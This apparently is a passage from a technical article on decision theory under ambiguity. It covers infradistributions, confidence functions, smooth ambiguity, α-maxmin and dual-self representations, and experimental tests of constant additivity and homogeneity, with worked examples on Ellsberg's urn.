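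Any two of the three properties imply that I is crisp. If b = 0 and λ + b = 1, then λ = 1. If λ = 1 and λ + b = 1, then b = 0. Homogeneity and constant additivity give b = 0 and λ = 1 directly.

The mass λ determines how caution responds to the baseline. Adding a sure payment c to a gamble f raises m(f) + b by λc. In a homogeneous infradistribution, every minimal pair has λ ≥ 1, so the value rises by at least c and the person becomes less cautious as the baseline improves. In a cohomogeneous one, every minimal pair has λ ≤ 1, so the value rises by at most c and the person becomes more cautious as it improves.

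A cohomogeneous functional is easier to understand with one extra state, in which every gamble pays 1. Since b = 1 − λ, the pair (m, b) is an ordinary probability distribution that gives the extra state probability b. In the table's example, one of the two distributions gives probability 1/2 to the second state and 1/2 to the extra state. Adding a sure payment to a gamble does not change what the extra state pays, so the gamble's value rises by less than the full payment. Such functionals arise when an agent learns that an event has happened and counts every gamble as paying 1 if the event had not happened.

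### When payoffs stay between 0 and 1

Whether a functional seems to violate constant additivity can depend on the range of payoffs. The cohomogeneous example, I(x, y) = min(x, 0.5y + 0.5), assigns every constant c between 0 and 1 the value c, because c ≤ 0.5c + 0.5 whenever c ≤ 1. But it assigns (0.9, 0) the value 0.5, and adding 0.1 to both payoffs gives (1, 0.1), which has the value 0.55 instead of the 0.6 that constant additivity requires.

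If payoffs can exceed 1, the functional no longer gives every constant its own value. For example, it values a sure payoff of 2 at min(2, 1.5) = 1.5. The same happens with every infradistribution that violates constant additivity, because a monotone and concave functional on all bounded gambles with I(c) = c for every constant must be constant additive. By concavity, the mixture (1 − ε)f + ε(c/ε) is worth at least (1 − ε)I(f) + c for any small ε > 0. As ε shrinks, the mixture approaches f + c, so I(f + c) ≥ I(f) + c. Applying this result to the gamble f + c and the constant −c gives I(f) ≥ I(f + c) − c, which is the opposite inequality.

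The proof needs the constant c/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. If no payoff can exceed 1, ε must be at least c. For c = 0.1, the best we can do is write (1, 0.1) as a mixture of (1, 0) with weight 0.9 and a sure 1 with weight 0.1. Concavity then guarantees a value of at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is exactly the value I assigns.

An agent with utility between 0 and 1 can therefore value every sure payoff correctly and still violate constant additivity. To test the axiom, we have to add a constant to the payoffs of an uncertain gamble. Infra-Bayesian theory at first used payoffs between 0 and 1. It later allowed all bounded payoffs, mainly because the operations that combine infradistributions behave better in that setting.

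Any two of the properties still imply the third on the narrower range. Homogeneity covers mixtures with a sure 0, and cohomogeneity covers mixtures with a sure 1. Mixing a gamble with any other constant c amounts to mixing it with 0 and 1 in the right proportions, so together they give the same equation as certainty independence, I(αf + (1−α)c) = αI(f) + (1−α)c.

### Confidence functions

A crisp infradistribution describes a guarantee. If f is worth v and the true distribution is in the set C, the expected payoff is at least v. If the true distribution is outside C, there is no guarantee at all. The other kinds give a guarantee that weakens gradually:

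- With a penalty c(p), the expected payoff under p is at least v − c(p).
- In the homogeneous case, it is at least v/λ, where λ is the mass attached to p.
- In the cohomogeneous case, it falls short of 1 by at most (1 − v)/λ.

The set of distributions becomes a fuzzy set, whose members belong to it to different degrees. The word "crisp" comes from the contrast with fuzzy sets.

Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, reached the homogeneous case from preferences, also by way of fuzzy sets. They give each distribution p a degree of confidence κ(p) between 0 and 1, and discard distributions below a threshold κ₀ > 0. A gamble with non-negative payoffs is worth

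I(f) = min over p with κ(p) ≥ κ₀ of E_p(f)/κ(p).

This is the infradistribution formula with b = 0 and λ = 1/κ(p). The expected value under a distribution with full confidence is unchanged, while the expected value under one with a confidence of 1/2 is doubled. The latter distribution therefore determines the minimum only for gambles that have a very low expected value under it.

Their axioms require a worst outcome, whose utility is 0. They keep uncertainty aversion but replace certainty independence with two conditions, *worst independence* and *bounded attraction for certainty*. Worst independence makes I homogeneous. Under bounded attraction for certainty, adding a sure payment c raises I's value for a gamble by at most δc, for some fixed δ ≥ 1. The threshold is κ₀ = 1/δ. If δ = 1, only distributions with full confidence count, and the rule is maxmin.

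Chateauneuf and Faro motivate the change with a gamble that pays 4 or 1 and is exactly as good as a sure 2. An even mixture of the gamble and the sure 2 pays 3 or 1.5. Certainty independence requires the mixture to be worth 2 as well, but a person might prefer the mixture because its worst payoff is higher. The functional min(x, 2y) from the table represents this preference, since it values (4, 1) at 2 and (3, 1.5) at 3. The value of 3 is the highest that Chateauneuf and Faro's axioms allow for the mixture when δ = 2.

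They also apply the model to Ellsberg's urn. The confidence κ(p) in a distribution p is 9 × p(black) × p(yellow) if p(red) = 1/3, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 when black and yellow are equally likely and falls towards 0 as the probability of either colour approaches 0. Among the distributions with confidence of at least 0.75, the probability of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

| Bet | Value with the confidence function | Maxmin over the same distributions |
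|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Red-or-yellow | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| Black-or-yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both columns reproduce Ellsberg's choices, but the person with the confidence function is less pessimistic about the same distributions. The columns also differ in how much a bet's value rises when its baseline improves. By symmetry, a bet on yellow is worth as much as a bet on black. Adding red to the winning colours of the bet on yellow raises the chance of winning by exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so constant additivity requires the value to rise by 1/3. The value rises by that amount under maxmin, from 0.167 to 0.5, but by 0.4 with the confidence function.

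Confidence is hard to infer from choices because more than one confidence function can fit the same preferences. The largest that fits, κ\*(p), is the lowest ratio E_p(f)/I(f) over all gambles f with positive value. For a maxmin person who thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, κ\* is 1 in that range but still 0.5 for a chance of 0.2. A bet on heads is then worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at that chance, the same as its maxmin value, so including the chance of 0.2 doesn't change the bet's value. But Chateauneuf and Faro show that a small distortion of κ\* can change it. If a chance of 0.15 is given the confidence of 0.5 instead, the bet is worth only 0.3. Allowing negative payoffs would rule out many of the confidence functions that fit, because a confidence of 0.5 would make a sure loss of 1 worth −2, and no maxmin person would value it that way.

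Greater confidence also means greater aversion to ambiguity, because dividing the expected payoff under p by κ(p) raises it less when κ(p) is higher. Someone with full confidence in every distribution values each gamble at its lowest payoff.

### Why quasi-concavity is no longer enough

All the functionals so far are concave, but uncertainty aversion by itself implies only quasi-concavity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof gets from quasi-concavity to concavity by shifting one gamble by a constant, which requires constant additivity.

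Homogeneity can also be used to derive concavity from quasi-concavity, by scaling. Suppose I(f) and I(g) are positive. Then f/I(f) and g/I(g) are both worth 1, so by quasi-concavity any mixture of them is worth at least 1. The gamble αf + (1−α)g is such a mixture multiplied by αI(f) + (1−α)I(g), so by homogeneity it is worth at least αI(f) + (1−α)I(g), as concavity requires. Cohomogeneity works the same way, except that it scales distances from 1 instead of distances from 0. If I has none of these properties, there is no way to turn two gambles of different value into equally good ones and know how this changes the value of their mixture.

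Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, studied what remains. They assume that preferences are complete, transitive, monotone and averse to uncertainty, and obtain a representation that includes most of the models in use. With the usual technical conditions, it has the form

I(f) = inf over p of G(E_p(f), p),

where G is increasing in its first argument. For each p, G(E_p(f), p) ranks gambles by their expected value under p, so it is quasi-concave. The infimum of quasi-concave functions is also quasi-concave.

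| Model | G(t, p) |
|---|---|
| Set of probabilities | t if p is in C, infinite otherwise |
| Penalty | t + c(p) |
| Confidence function | t/κ(p), for t ≥ 0 |
| Cohomogeneous infradistribution | λ(p)t + 1 − λ(p) |

G is a straight line in t in these four models, which is why they are concave. In general, G can curve in either direction, so a distribution's effect on the value may depend on the baseline in almost any way.

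### Smooth ambiguity

The best-known model in this larger class is *smooth ambiguity*, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005. A person has several candidate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on, and gives each a subjective probability μ₁, μ₂ and so on. They compute the expected value of a gamble under each candidate, apply an increasing function φ to it, and average the results:

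φ(I(f)) = Σ μⱼ φ(E_pⱼ(f)).

A linear φ gives ordinary expected value. A concave φ makes the person dislike gambles whose expected values vary widely across candidates, much as a concave utility function makes people dislike risk.

The shape of φ determines which axioms hold. *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) shows that constant additivity corresponds to an exponential φ, and homogeneity to a power function. Only a linear φ gives both properties, and it makes the person neutral to ambiguity.

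The earlier entropy penalty on the possible compositions of Ellsberg's urn is an example with an exponential φ. Now let φ be the square root, again with equal weight on an urn with no black balls and an urn with no yellow balls. A bet that wins with chance x in the first urn and y in the second is worth ((√x + √y)/2)². The red-or-yellow bet has chances of 1 and 1/3, so it is worth 0.622.

This is the same number as in the confidence table. Put weight w on the urn with no black balls and 1 − w on the other, which makes the confidence function 9 × p(black) × p(yellow) equal to 4w(1−w). Dividing the expected value by it gives

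[wx + (1−w)y] / 4w(1−w) = [x/(1−w) + y/w] / 4,

and the lowest value of this expression over all w is ((√x + √y)/2)². The two models therefore agree on every bet, apart from the effect of the threshold, which raises the black bet from 0.167 to 0.222. One person averages over two urns with a concave φ, the other takes a worst case over distributions with varying confidence, and their choices would be identical without the threshold.

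Other choices of φ give functionals that are not concave. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, and write each gamble as its pair of expected values, one under each candidate. Let φ(t) = 2t for t ≤ 1 and φ(t) = t + 1 for t > 1, so φ is concave with a kink at 1.

- (0, 1) is worth 0.5, its average, because both values are on the steep part.
- (1, 3) is worth 2, its average, because both values are on the flatter part.
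- Their even mixture is (0.5, 2). The average of φ is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the mixture is worth 1.

The values of (0, 1) and (1, 3) average 1.25, which is more than the value of their equal mixture, so I is not concave. I is still quasi-concave, because the average of a concave φ is concave. I also gives every constant its own value. The person is averse to ambiguity only when it straddles the kink, and mixing the two gambles creates such ambiguity.

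With the same φ, the gambles (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 10) are worth 0.5, 0.375 and 0.45 per unit, so the value per unit falls and then rises as the stake grows. For a concave functional with I(0) = 0, it can only stay the same or fall.

### A different weighting at each level

A more recent model, which uses *capacities*, lets the weights on events change with how good a gamble is. A capacity ν gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. An event gets at least as much weight as any event it contains, but the weights of an event and its complement need not add up to 1. A gamble that pays x if an event A occurs and a smaller amount y otherwise is worth y + ν(A)(x − y). The Choquet integral extends this formula to gambles with more than two payoffs.

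*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) gives each value v strictly between 0 and 1 its own capacity ν_v. A gamble's value is the v at which its Choquet integral under ν_v equals v. The same capacity therefore applies to all gambles of equal value.

Suppose ν_v(A) = 0.3 + 0.2v for an event A, and the same for its complement.

| Payoff if A | Payoff otherwise | Equation for v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
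| 0.5 | 0 | v = 0.5(0.3 + 0.2v) | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | v = 0.5 + 0.5(0.3 + 0.2v) | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0 | v = 0.3 + 0.2v | 0.375 |

Adding 0.5 to both payoffs raises the value by 0.556, from 0.167 to 0.722, so constant additivity fails. Ozbek proves that, within the model, I(f + c) = I(f) + c holds for all gambles f and constants c exactly when the capacity is the same at every level.

If a person is averse to uncertainty at every level, each capacity corresponds to a set of probabilities, and the value of a gamble is its lowest expectation over the set for its own level. In the example, the probability of A lies between 0.3 + 0.2v and 0.7 − 0.2v, so the set shrinks as v rises. Ozbek cautions that a smaller set may mean that the person perceives less ambiguity or that they mind it less, and we cannot tell which from their preferences. The functional is quasi-concave but not concave, since doubling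 the bet on A from 0.5 to 1 more than doubles its value, from 0.167 to 0.375.

An experimenter can measure the weights directly. If a person is indifferent between a sure v and a gamble that pays v + r when A occurs and v − s otherwise, then ν_v(A) = s/(r + s). Repeating this at different values of v shows whether the capacity changes with v.

The main axiom is a weak form of independence for comonotonic gambles. If two comonotonic gambles are equally good, every mixture of them must be exactly as good as either. A constant is comonotonic with every gamble, so mixing a gamble with its own certainty equivalent never changes its value. Chateauneuf and Faro's example violates this axiom, because the mixture of (4, 1) with its certainty equivalent, a sure 2, is better than both. The two models therefore give incompatible explanations of why the response to the baseline changes, and a single comparison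 between a gamble and such a mixture can distinguish them.

### Experiments

Baillon and Placido tested constant additivity and homogeneity with variations on Ellsberg's urn. The urn always contained 10 yellow and green balls in an unknown proportion, with at least one of each, and the experimenters added known numbers of balls in other colours. Subjects chose repeatedly between a bet on the urn and a lottery for the same €30 prize with a known chance of winning. The chance at which they switched is their value I(f), on a scale where the prize has utility 1.

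With 5 red and 5 black balls added, a bet on yellow wins with an unknown chance of at most 9/20. If red also wins, the chance rises by 1/4 however many yellow balls there are, so constant additivity predicts that the bet's value rises by 1/4. If black wins as well, it predicts a total rise of 1/2. To test homogeneity, the experimenters changed the number of losing balls. Without the red and black balls, a yellow ball is twice as likely to be drawn, so homogeneity predicts that the value of the bet on yellow doubles.

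Baillon and Placido recruited 78 participants at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded 8 who repeatedly chose plainly worse options. In all four tests of constant additivity, the values of the remaining 70 rose on average by 0.02 to 0.04 more than the axiom predicts. In all six tests of homogeneity, values at the lower chance of winning were 0.01 to 0.03 lower than homogeneity predicts. Caution therefore decreased both when the baseline improved and when the stakes grew.

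The averages hide large differences between people.

| As the baseline improves | Caution rises with the stakes | Caution stays constant | Caution falls with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution rises | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Caution stays constant | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Caution falls | 0 | 6 | 25 |

A worst case over a fixed set of probabilities requires both kinds of constancy, a pattern that fits 18 of the 70 subjects. In the largest group, of 25 subjects, caution fell in both respects. No infradistribution describes this group, with or without constant additivity, because concavity and I(0) = 0 rule out caution that falls as the stakes rise. Quasi-concave functionals, such as the example with level-dependent capacities, can describe those in the group who are averse to ambiguity.

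This evidence is limited. Only 29 of the 70 subjects were averse to ambiguity overall, and 35 were roughly neutral. Of the 29, 15 became less cautious as the baseline improved and 10 stayed the same. The average effects are also small enough that the way people treat known probabilities could explain them. The tests assume that people maximize expected utility when the odds are known, but the subjects were risk seeking when the chance of winning was 1/4 and risk averse when it was 3/4. Baillon and Placido calculated that a common form of this distortion would bias the tests of constant additivity by at most 5%, and they classified a subject as departing from constancy only beyond that margin.

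Raising the baseline utility also differs from adding money. If a person has exponential utility for money, u(x) = −exp(−ρx), an extra €10 in every outcome multiplies all their utilities by the same factor instead of adding a constant. Whether their caution changes with wealth therefore depends on homogeneity, not on constant additivity. Among 22 risk-averse subjects whose attitude to risk did not change with the amount of money, greater wealth would make 10 more averse to ambiguity, make 3 less averse and leave 9 unchanged.

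Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, studied students and policy makers, and also found that caution decreases as the baseline improves. But they found that it stays constant relative to the stakes. Confidence functions and smooth ambiguity with a power function predict this combination. Constant additivity fails in the same direction in both experiments, but their results conflict on homogeneity. Neither experiment supports cohomogeneous functionals as a description of people, since these make caution rise with the baseline.

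In *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) tested the preference axioms that imply constant additivity. Their subjects' choices conflicted with both certainty independence and the weaker version that penalty models assume, so replacing a set of probabilities with a penalty does not remove the conflict. They call for models in which a person's attitude to ambiguity depends on the chances of winning.

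## Without concavity: mixed attitudes to ambiguity

Many people dislike unknown odds in some bets and seek them in others. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with an urn of balls in up to ten colours, in unknown proportions. Most subjects prefer a 50% chance of $10 to a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is one of any five chosen colours. But many prefer the same bet on a single colour to a 10% chance of $10.

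No superadditive functional fits the second choice. By symmetry, all ten single-colour bets have the same value v, and v is above 0.1. Together the ten bets pay exactly 1, so superadditivity would require 10v to be at most 1.

We therefore drop concavity and keep monotonicity, constant additivity and positive homogeneity. For preferences, this means dropping uncertainty aversion from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, call the resulting preferences *invariant biseparable*. "Biseparable" refers to gambles with two payoffs, which these preferences value by giving each event a fixed weight, as a capacity does. "Invariant" means the functional stays the same if we choose a different zero and unit for utility.

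### A maximum of minimums

Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that these preferences have a *dual-self* representation. There is a collection of closed convex sets of probabilities such that

I(f) = max over P in the collection of [min over p in P of E_p(f)].

"Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences" describes the choice as a game between two sides of a person, Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism picks a set P from a collection of sets of probability distributions to make the expected value of f as high as possible, and Pessimism then picks a distribution from P to make it as low as possible. If the collection contains only one set, Optimism has no choice and the rule is maxmin, which values f at its lowest expected value over that set. If every set contains only one distribution, Pessimism has no choice and f is valued at its highest expected value over those distributions.

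The median of three payoffs is a simple example. It is monotone, constant additive and positively homogeneous, and

median(x, y, z) = max[min(x, y), min(x, z), min(y, z)].

Optimism picks two of the three states, and Pessimism then picks whichever of the two pays less. For the gamble (3, 2, 1), Optimism picks the first two states and Pessimism picks the second, so the result is 2.

Any maximum of minimums has the three properties, because each minimum has them and taking a maximum preserves them. For the converse, we construct the collection from I. With finitely many states, the collection can consist of one set P_f for each gamble f, where P_f contains all distributions under which f has an expected value of at least I(f).

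1. I(f) lies between the lowest and the highest payoff of f, so some distribution gives f an expected value of exactly I(f). The lowest expected value of f over P_f is therefore I(f), and the maximum over the collection is at least I(f).
2. Suppose another set P_g gave f a lowest expected value above I(f). Let F = f − I(f) and G = g − I(g). By constant additivity, both are worth 0. Every distribution that gives G an expected value of 0 or more then gives F a positive expected value.
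3. By a separation theorem, there is a number a ≥ 0 for which F pays more than aG in every state. (The theorem allows one other case, that G is negative in every state, but then G would be worth less than 0.)
4. By positive homogeneity aG is worth 0, so by monotonicity and constant additivity F is worth more than 0. This contradicts step 2, so the maximum is exactly I(f).

Chandrasekher and colleagues show that the same functionals can be written with the two moves reversed, as a minimum of maximums, though generally with a different collection of sets. They also extend the theorem to preferences without positive homogeneity, for which Optimism chooses a penalty function instead of a set.

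### Mixing the worst case and the best case

The best-known special case is *α-maxmin*, which goes back to a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. It uses one set C and a fixed weight α between 0 and 1:

I(f) = α × (lowest expected value over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value over C).

On Ellsberg's urn, let C contain every split of the 60 unknown balls.

| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Value if α = 1/4 | Value if α = 3/4 |
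|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With α = 3/4 the person makes Ellsberg's choices, and with α = 1/4 they make the opposite ones. When α = 1/4, the bets on black and on yellow are worth 1/2 each, but the bet on black-or-yellow is worth only 2/3, so superadditivity fails. Concavity also fails, because an even mixture of the bets on black and yellow is worth only 1/3, so the person prefers either bet to this hedge.

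In the dual-self form, Optimism chooses a range of width 1/6 for the probability of black, anywhere between 0 and 2/3. For the black bet, Optimism chooses the range from 1/2 to 2/3 and Pessimism picks 1/2. For the yellow bet, Optimism chooses the range from 0 to 1/6 and Pessimism picks 1/6, so yellow has probability 1/2.

The α-maxmin rule can also reproduce both choices from the ten-colour urn. Let C contain every distribution that gives each colour a probability of at least 0.08, and let α = 0.6. A single colour then has a probability between 0.08 and 0.28, so a bet on it is worth 0.16, more than a 10% chance of the prize. Five colours have a combined probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so a bet on them is worth 0.48, less than a 50% chance.

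This person likes some hedges and dislikes others. An even mixture of a bet on five colours and a bet on the other five gives 0.5 for certain, which the person prefers to either bet. An even mixture of all ten single-colour bets gives 0.1 for certain, which the person likes less than any of those bets. Chandrasekher and colleagues relate such patterns to how much the sets in the collection overlap. The table concerns *complete hedges*, in which mixing equally good gambles removes all uncertainty.

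| Overlap between the sets in the collection | Attitude to hedging |
|---|---|
| All sets share every distribution that matters to the person's choices | Every mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either |
| All sets share at least one distribution | Every complete hedge is at least as good as the gambles in it |
| Any k sets share at least one distribution | The same, for complete hedges of k gambles |

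Suppose all the sets share some distribution p. Whichever set Optimism chooses, Pessimism can pick p from it, so I(f) is never above E_p(f). Therefore, if several gambles are each worth v, each has an expected value of at least v under p, and any mixture of them that gives a sure payoff must pay at least v.

The sets for the median example are the three pairs of states. Any two pairs share a state, so someone who uses the median accepts every complete hedge of two equally good gambles. But no state is in all three pairs, and a complete hedge of three equally good gambles can be worth less than each of them. The bets (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are each worth 1, while their even mixture is a sure 2/3.

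### Familiar and unfamiliar risks

Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on what a bet is about. In an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, which Ghirardato and colleagues recount, 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced bets on the temperature in San Francisco and Istanbul. On average, they would pay about $41 for a pair of complementary bets on San Francisco but only $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul. Some investors are averse to ambiguity about foreign stock markets but seek it in their domestic market, while others show the reverse pattern.

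The α-maxmin rule can't describe a person who seeks ambiguity from one source and avoids it from another. Let the probability of an event range from l to u. The values of a bet on the event and a bet against it add up to

1 − (2α − 1)(u − l).

For every event, the sum is at most 1 if α is above 1/2 and at least 1 if α is below 1/2. With a single weight, the person is therefore either averse to all ambiguity or attracted to all of it, at least as measured by such pairs of bets.

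The general dual-self rule is more flexible. Suppose Pessimism controls the probabilities for the foreign market and Optimism those for the domestic one, with a weight of 1/2 each. Formally, the person averages the minimum expected value over distributions that give a domestic rise probability 1/2 and the maximum expected value over distributions that give a foreign rise probability 1/2. Bets on a domestic rise and on a domestic fall are then worth 0.75 each, while the corresponding foreign bets are worth 0.25 each.

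Subjects who avoid ambiguity when a bet can win often seek it when the same bet can lose, and a functional with constant additivity cannot describe this reversal. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a bet that pays 1 if red is drawn is worth 0.4 to someone, as is the same bet on black. Losing 1 if black is drawn is the same as paying 1 for certain and winning 1 if red is drawn, so constant additivity gives it a value of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. A known 50% chance of losing 1 is worth −0.5, so this person avoids ambiguity in losses too.

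### One functional, many sets

It is tempting to interpret C as what the person believes and α as how they feel about it. But the same choices are usually compatible with many pairs of C and α. Suppose there are two states, a and b, and C contains every p(a) from 0.5 − d to 0.5 + d. A gamble that pays x in a and y in b is worth

(x + y)/2 − (2α − 1)d|x − y|.

Only the product (2α − 1)d affects the value.

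| α | d | Range of p(a) | (2α − 1)d | Value of a bet of 1 on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A completely cautious person who is fairly sure of the odds and a slightly cautious person who knows nothing about them agree on the value of every gamble.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, determine exactly which pairs (α, C) give the same choices when α is not 1/2 and C contains more than one distribution. The choices determine whether α is above or below 1/2. On either side, an α closer to 1/2 requires a larger set, and each α has at most one set that fits. If α is exactly 1/2, more than one set can fit. If C is also symmetric around one distribution, the highest and lowest expected values average to the expected value under that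 distribution, so the choices show no sign of ambiguity.

The difference matters once the person learns something. Frick and colleagues compare two people who face three possible states. One uses maxmin and considers probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3 for the first state. The other has α = 3/4 and considers probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6. Both think the remaining two states are equally likely, and they agree on the value of every gamble. For example, a bet on the first state is worth 1/3 to both. They then learn that the third state did not occur, and each updates every distribution in their set by Bayes' rule. The bet is now worth 0.5 to the maxmin person but about 0.44 to the other. Under this updating rule, someone's earlier choices are therefore not enough to predict how they will respond to evidence.

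### What identifies α and the set

Frick and colleagues solve the problem by observing two rankings, as in the account of objective and subjective rationality. The objective ranking, which covers only comparisons beyond dispute, again follows Bewley's rule, but the subjective one now only has to satisfy the axioms for invariant biseparable preferences. One further axiom, *security-potential dominance*, connects them. It uses two comparisons between gambles f and g:

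- f is *more secure* than g if f is objectively at least as good as every sure payoff that g is objectively at least as good as.
- f has *more potential* than g if every sure payoff that is objectively at least as good as f is also objectively at least as good as g.

If f is both more secure and has more potential, the axiom requires f to be subjectively at least as good as g.

Under Bewley's rule, security is m, the lowest expected value of f over the set, and potential is M, the highest. The axiom therefore makes I(f) depend only on m and M. Subtracting m from f and dividing by M − m gives a gamble whose lowest expected value is 0 and highest is 1. I assigns all such gambles the same value k, between 0 and 1. Reversing the two steps gives I(f) = m + k(M − m), which is α-maxmin with α = 1 − k.

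The objective ranking determines the set, and the subjective ranking then determines α, unless the set contains only one distribution. In the two-state example, suppose the bet on a is worth 0.4 to the person, but the highest sure payoff that the bet beats beyond dispute is 0.3. Then d is 0.2 and α is 0.75. The objective ranking is hard to observe. Frick and colleagues suggest charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, assuming that people won't pay to revise choices they consider beyond dispute.

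Other researchers have tried to do without a second ranking. *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann 2021) gives axioms for every α except 1/2, but the axioms refer to a particular α, so they do not determine its value. Ghirardato and colleagues derive a set from the person's choices and require α-maxmin to use that set. This gives a unique α, but *The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues 2011) proves that with finitely many states the requirement can hold only for α = 0 or α = 1, unless the set contains a single probability. It can hold for other values of α if the states form a continuum.

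With two states, positive homogeneity and constant additivity make I(x, y) linear when x is above y and linear when y is above x. The functional therefore uses one probability of a for gambles that pay more in a, and one for gambles that pay less in a. If the first probability is the lower one, the functional is a worst-case rule over the range between them. Otherwise it is a best-case rule. Every row in the table of equivalent pairs thus describes maxmin over the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

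### Extracting a set from any functional

Ghirardato and colleagues derive the set from the person's unambiguous comparisons, which are those that stay the same when both gambles are mixed in the same way with any third gamble. As with variational preferences, these comparisons follow Bewley's rule with a unique closed convex set C, whether the person likes or dislikes ambiguity. The distributions in C are the person's *relevant priors*. If the person follows maxmin, C is the set over which they take the minimum expectation. In a dual-self representation, C is the smallest closed convex set from which Optimism and Pessimism could together draw all their distributions.

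We can calculate C from the slopes of I. The slope in a state is the rate at which I(f) rises as f's value in that state increases. For an expected value, the slopes are the probabilities. For any invariant biseparable functional with finitely many states, monotonicity makes the slopes non-negative and constant additivity makes them add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution wherever I is differentiable, and C is the closed convex hull of all these distributions.

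On Ellsberg's urn with α = 1/4, the slopes for red, black and yellow are (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) when black pays more than yellow, and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) when yellow pays more. C therefore contains every probability of black from 1/6 to 1/2, a narrower range than the original 0 to 2/3. The highest expected value over C is 1/2 for the black bet and 5/6 for the red-or-yellow bet, as in the table. The mixture of caution and optimism over the original set is therefore equivalent here to a pure best-case rule over C.

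At a kink, such as where black and yellow pay the same, I has no single slope. The *Clarke differential* is the set of all limits of slopes at nearby gambles, together with their mixtures. If I is positively homogeneous, shrinking a gamble towards 0 doesn't change the slopes of I there, so every slope occurs arbitrarily close to 0. The Clarke differential at the zero gamble is therefore the whole of C.

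Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, extend the method to functionals that need not be concave, constant additive or positively homogeneous. They require little more than monotonicity, continuity and expected utility for lotteries with known odds. A closed convex set D of distributions is relevant if it meets two conditions:

- If f has at least as high an expected value as g under every distribution in D, then f is at least as good as g.
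- No smaller closed convex set has this property.

They prove that exactly one such set exists and that it is the set C of the unambiguous comparisons. To calculate it, we now have to collect slopes at every gamble, not only near 0, and divide them by their sum, because without constant additivity the slopes may not add up to 1. For functionals that are not smooth enough for Clarke's definition, they use R. T. Rockafellar's generalization of it.

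It is easiest to see why slopes are enough when the functional is smooth. If f − g has a non-negative expected value under every normalised slope, the value of I never falls along the straight line from g to f, so f is at least as good as g. Conversely, if f − g has a negative expected value under the slope at some gamble e, a small step from e in the direction f − g lowers the value of I. We can write such a step as replacing g by f in a mixture with a third gamble, so the preference for f does not hold in every mixture.

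Almost every functional considered so far therefore has relevant priors, but they rarely determine the functional. The median of three payoffs puts all the weight on the state with the middle payoff. Any state can have the middle payoff, so C contains every distribution. The lowest payoff and the highest payoff give the same C. With the entropy penalty, a large enough stake brings the worst-case distribution as close as we like to certainty about any state, so C again contains every distribution. C is the same whether the best guess is a fair coin or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and it is the same for every finite θ.

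For invariant biseparable preferences, Ghirardato and colleagues fill the gap with a weight that depends on the gamble:

I(f) = a(f) × (lowest expected value over C) + (1 − a(f)) × (highest expected value over C).

The weight a(f) is the same for any two gambles that rank the distributions in C in the same order. For the median, a(f) is 1 for a bet on one state and 0 for a bet on two. We can't choose C and a(f) freely, because most combinations violate monotonicity or certainty independence, or give a functional whose slopes produce a set other than C. C determines I only if we also know the rule for using it, as we do in maxmin.

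### Is the extracted set what the person perceives?

Ghirardato and colleagues interpret C as the ambiguity a person perceives, and a(f) as the person's attitude to it. C contains a single distribution exactly when the person maximizes expected value. A larger C means fewer unambiguous comparisons, as expected of someone who feels less well informed. If two people have the same utility and C, the one with the higher a(f) for every gamble is more averse to ambiguity.

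They also acknowledge two limits. Someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it has a single distribution in C. And the method attributes every violation of independence to ambiguity, although people violate independence even when all the odds are known.

A more serious objection is that C can change when only the person's attitude does. *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, 2014) illustrates this with the smooth ambiguity model. A person has two equally likely candidate distributions, utility lies between −1 and 1, and φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a higher θ means greater aversion to ambiguity. C consists of mixtures of the two candidates. The weight on either candidate is exactly 0.5 when φ is linear, ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 when θ = 0.1, and ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 when θ = 1. C therefore grows with the person's aversion to ambiguity even though the candidates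 and their probabilities stay the same.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi give a similar example but draw the opposite conclusion. Three savers use the smooth ambiguity model with a power function, and each has two equally likely possible values for the probability that an investment does well.

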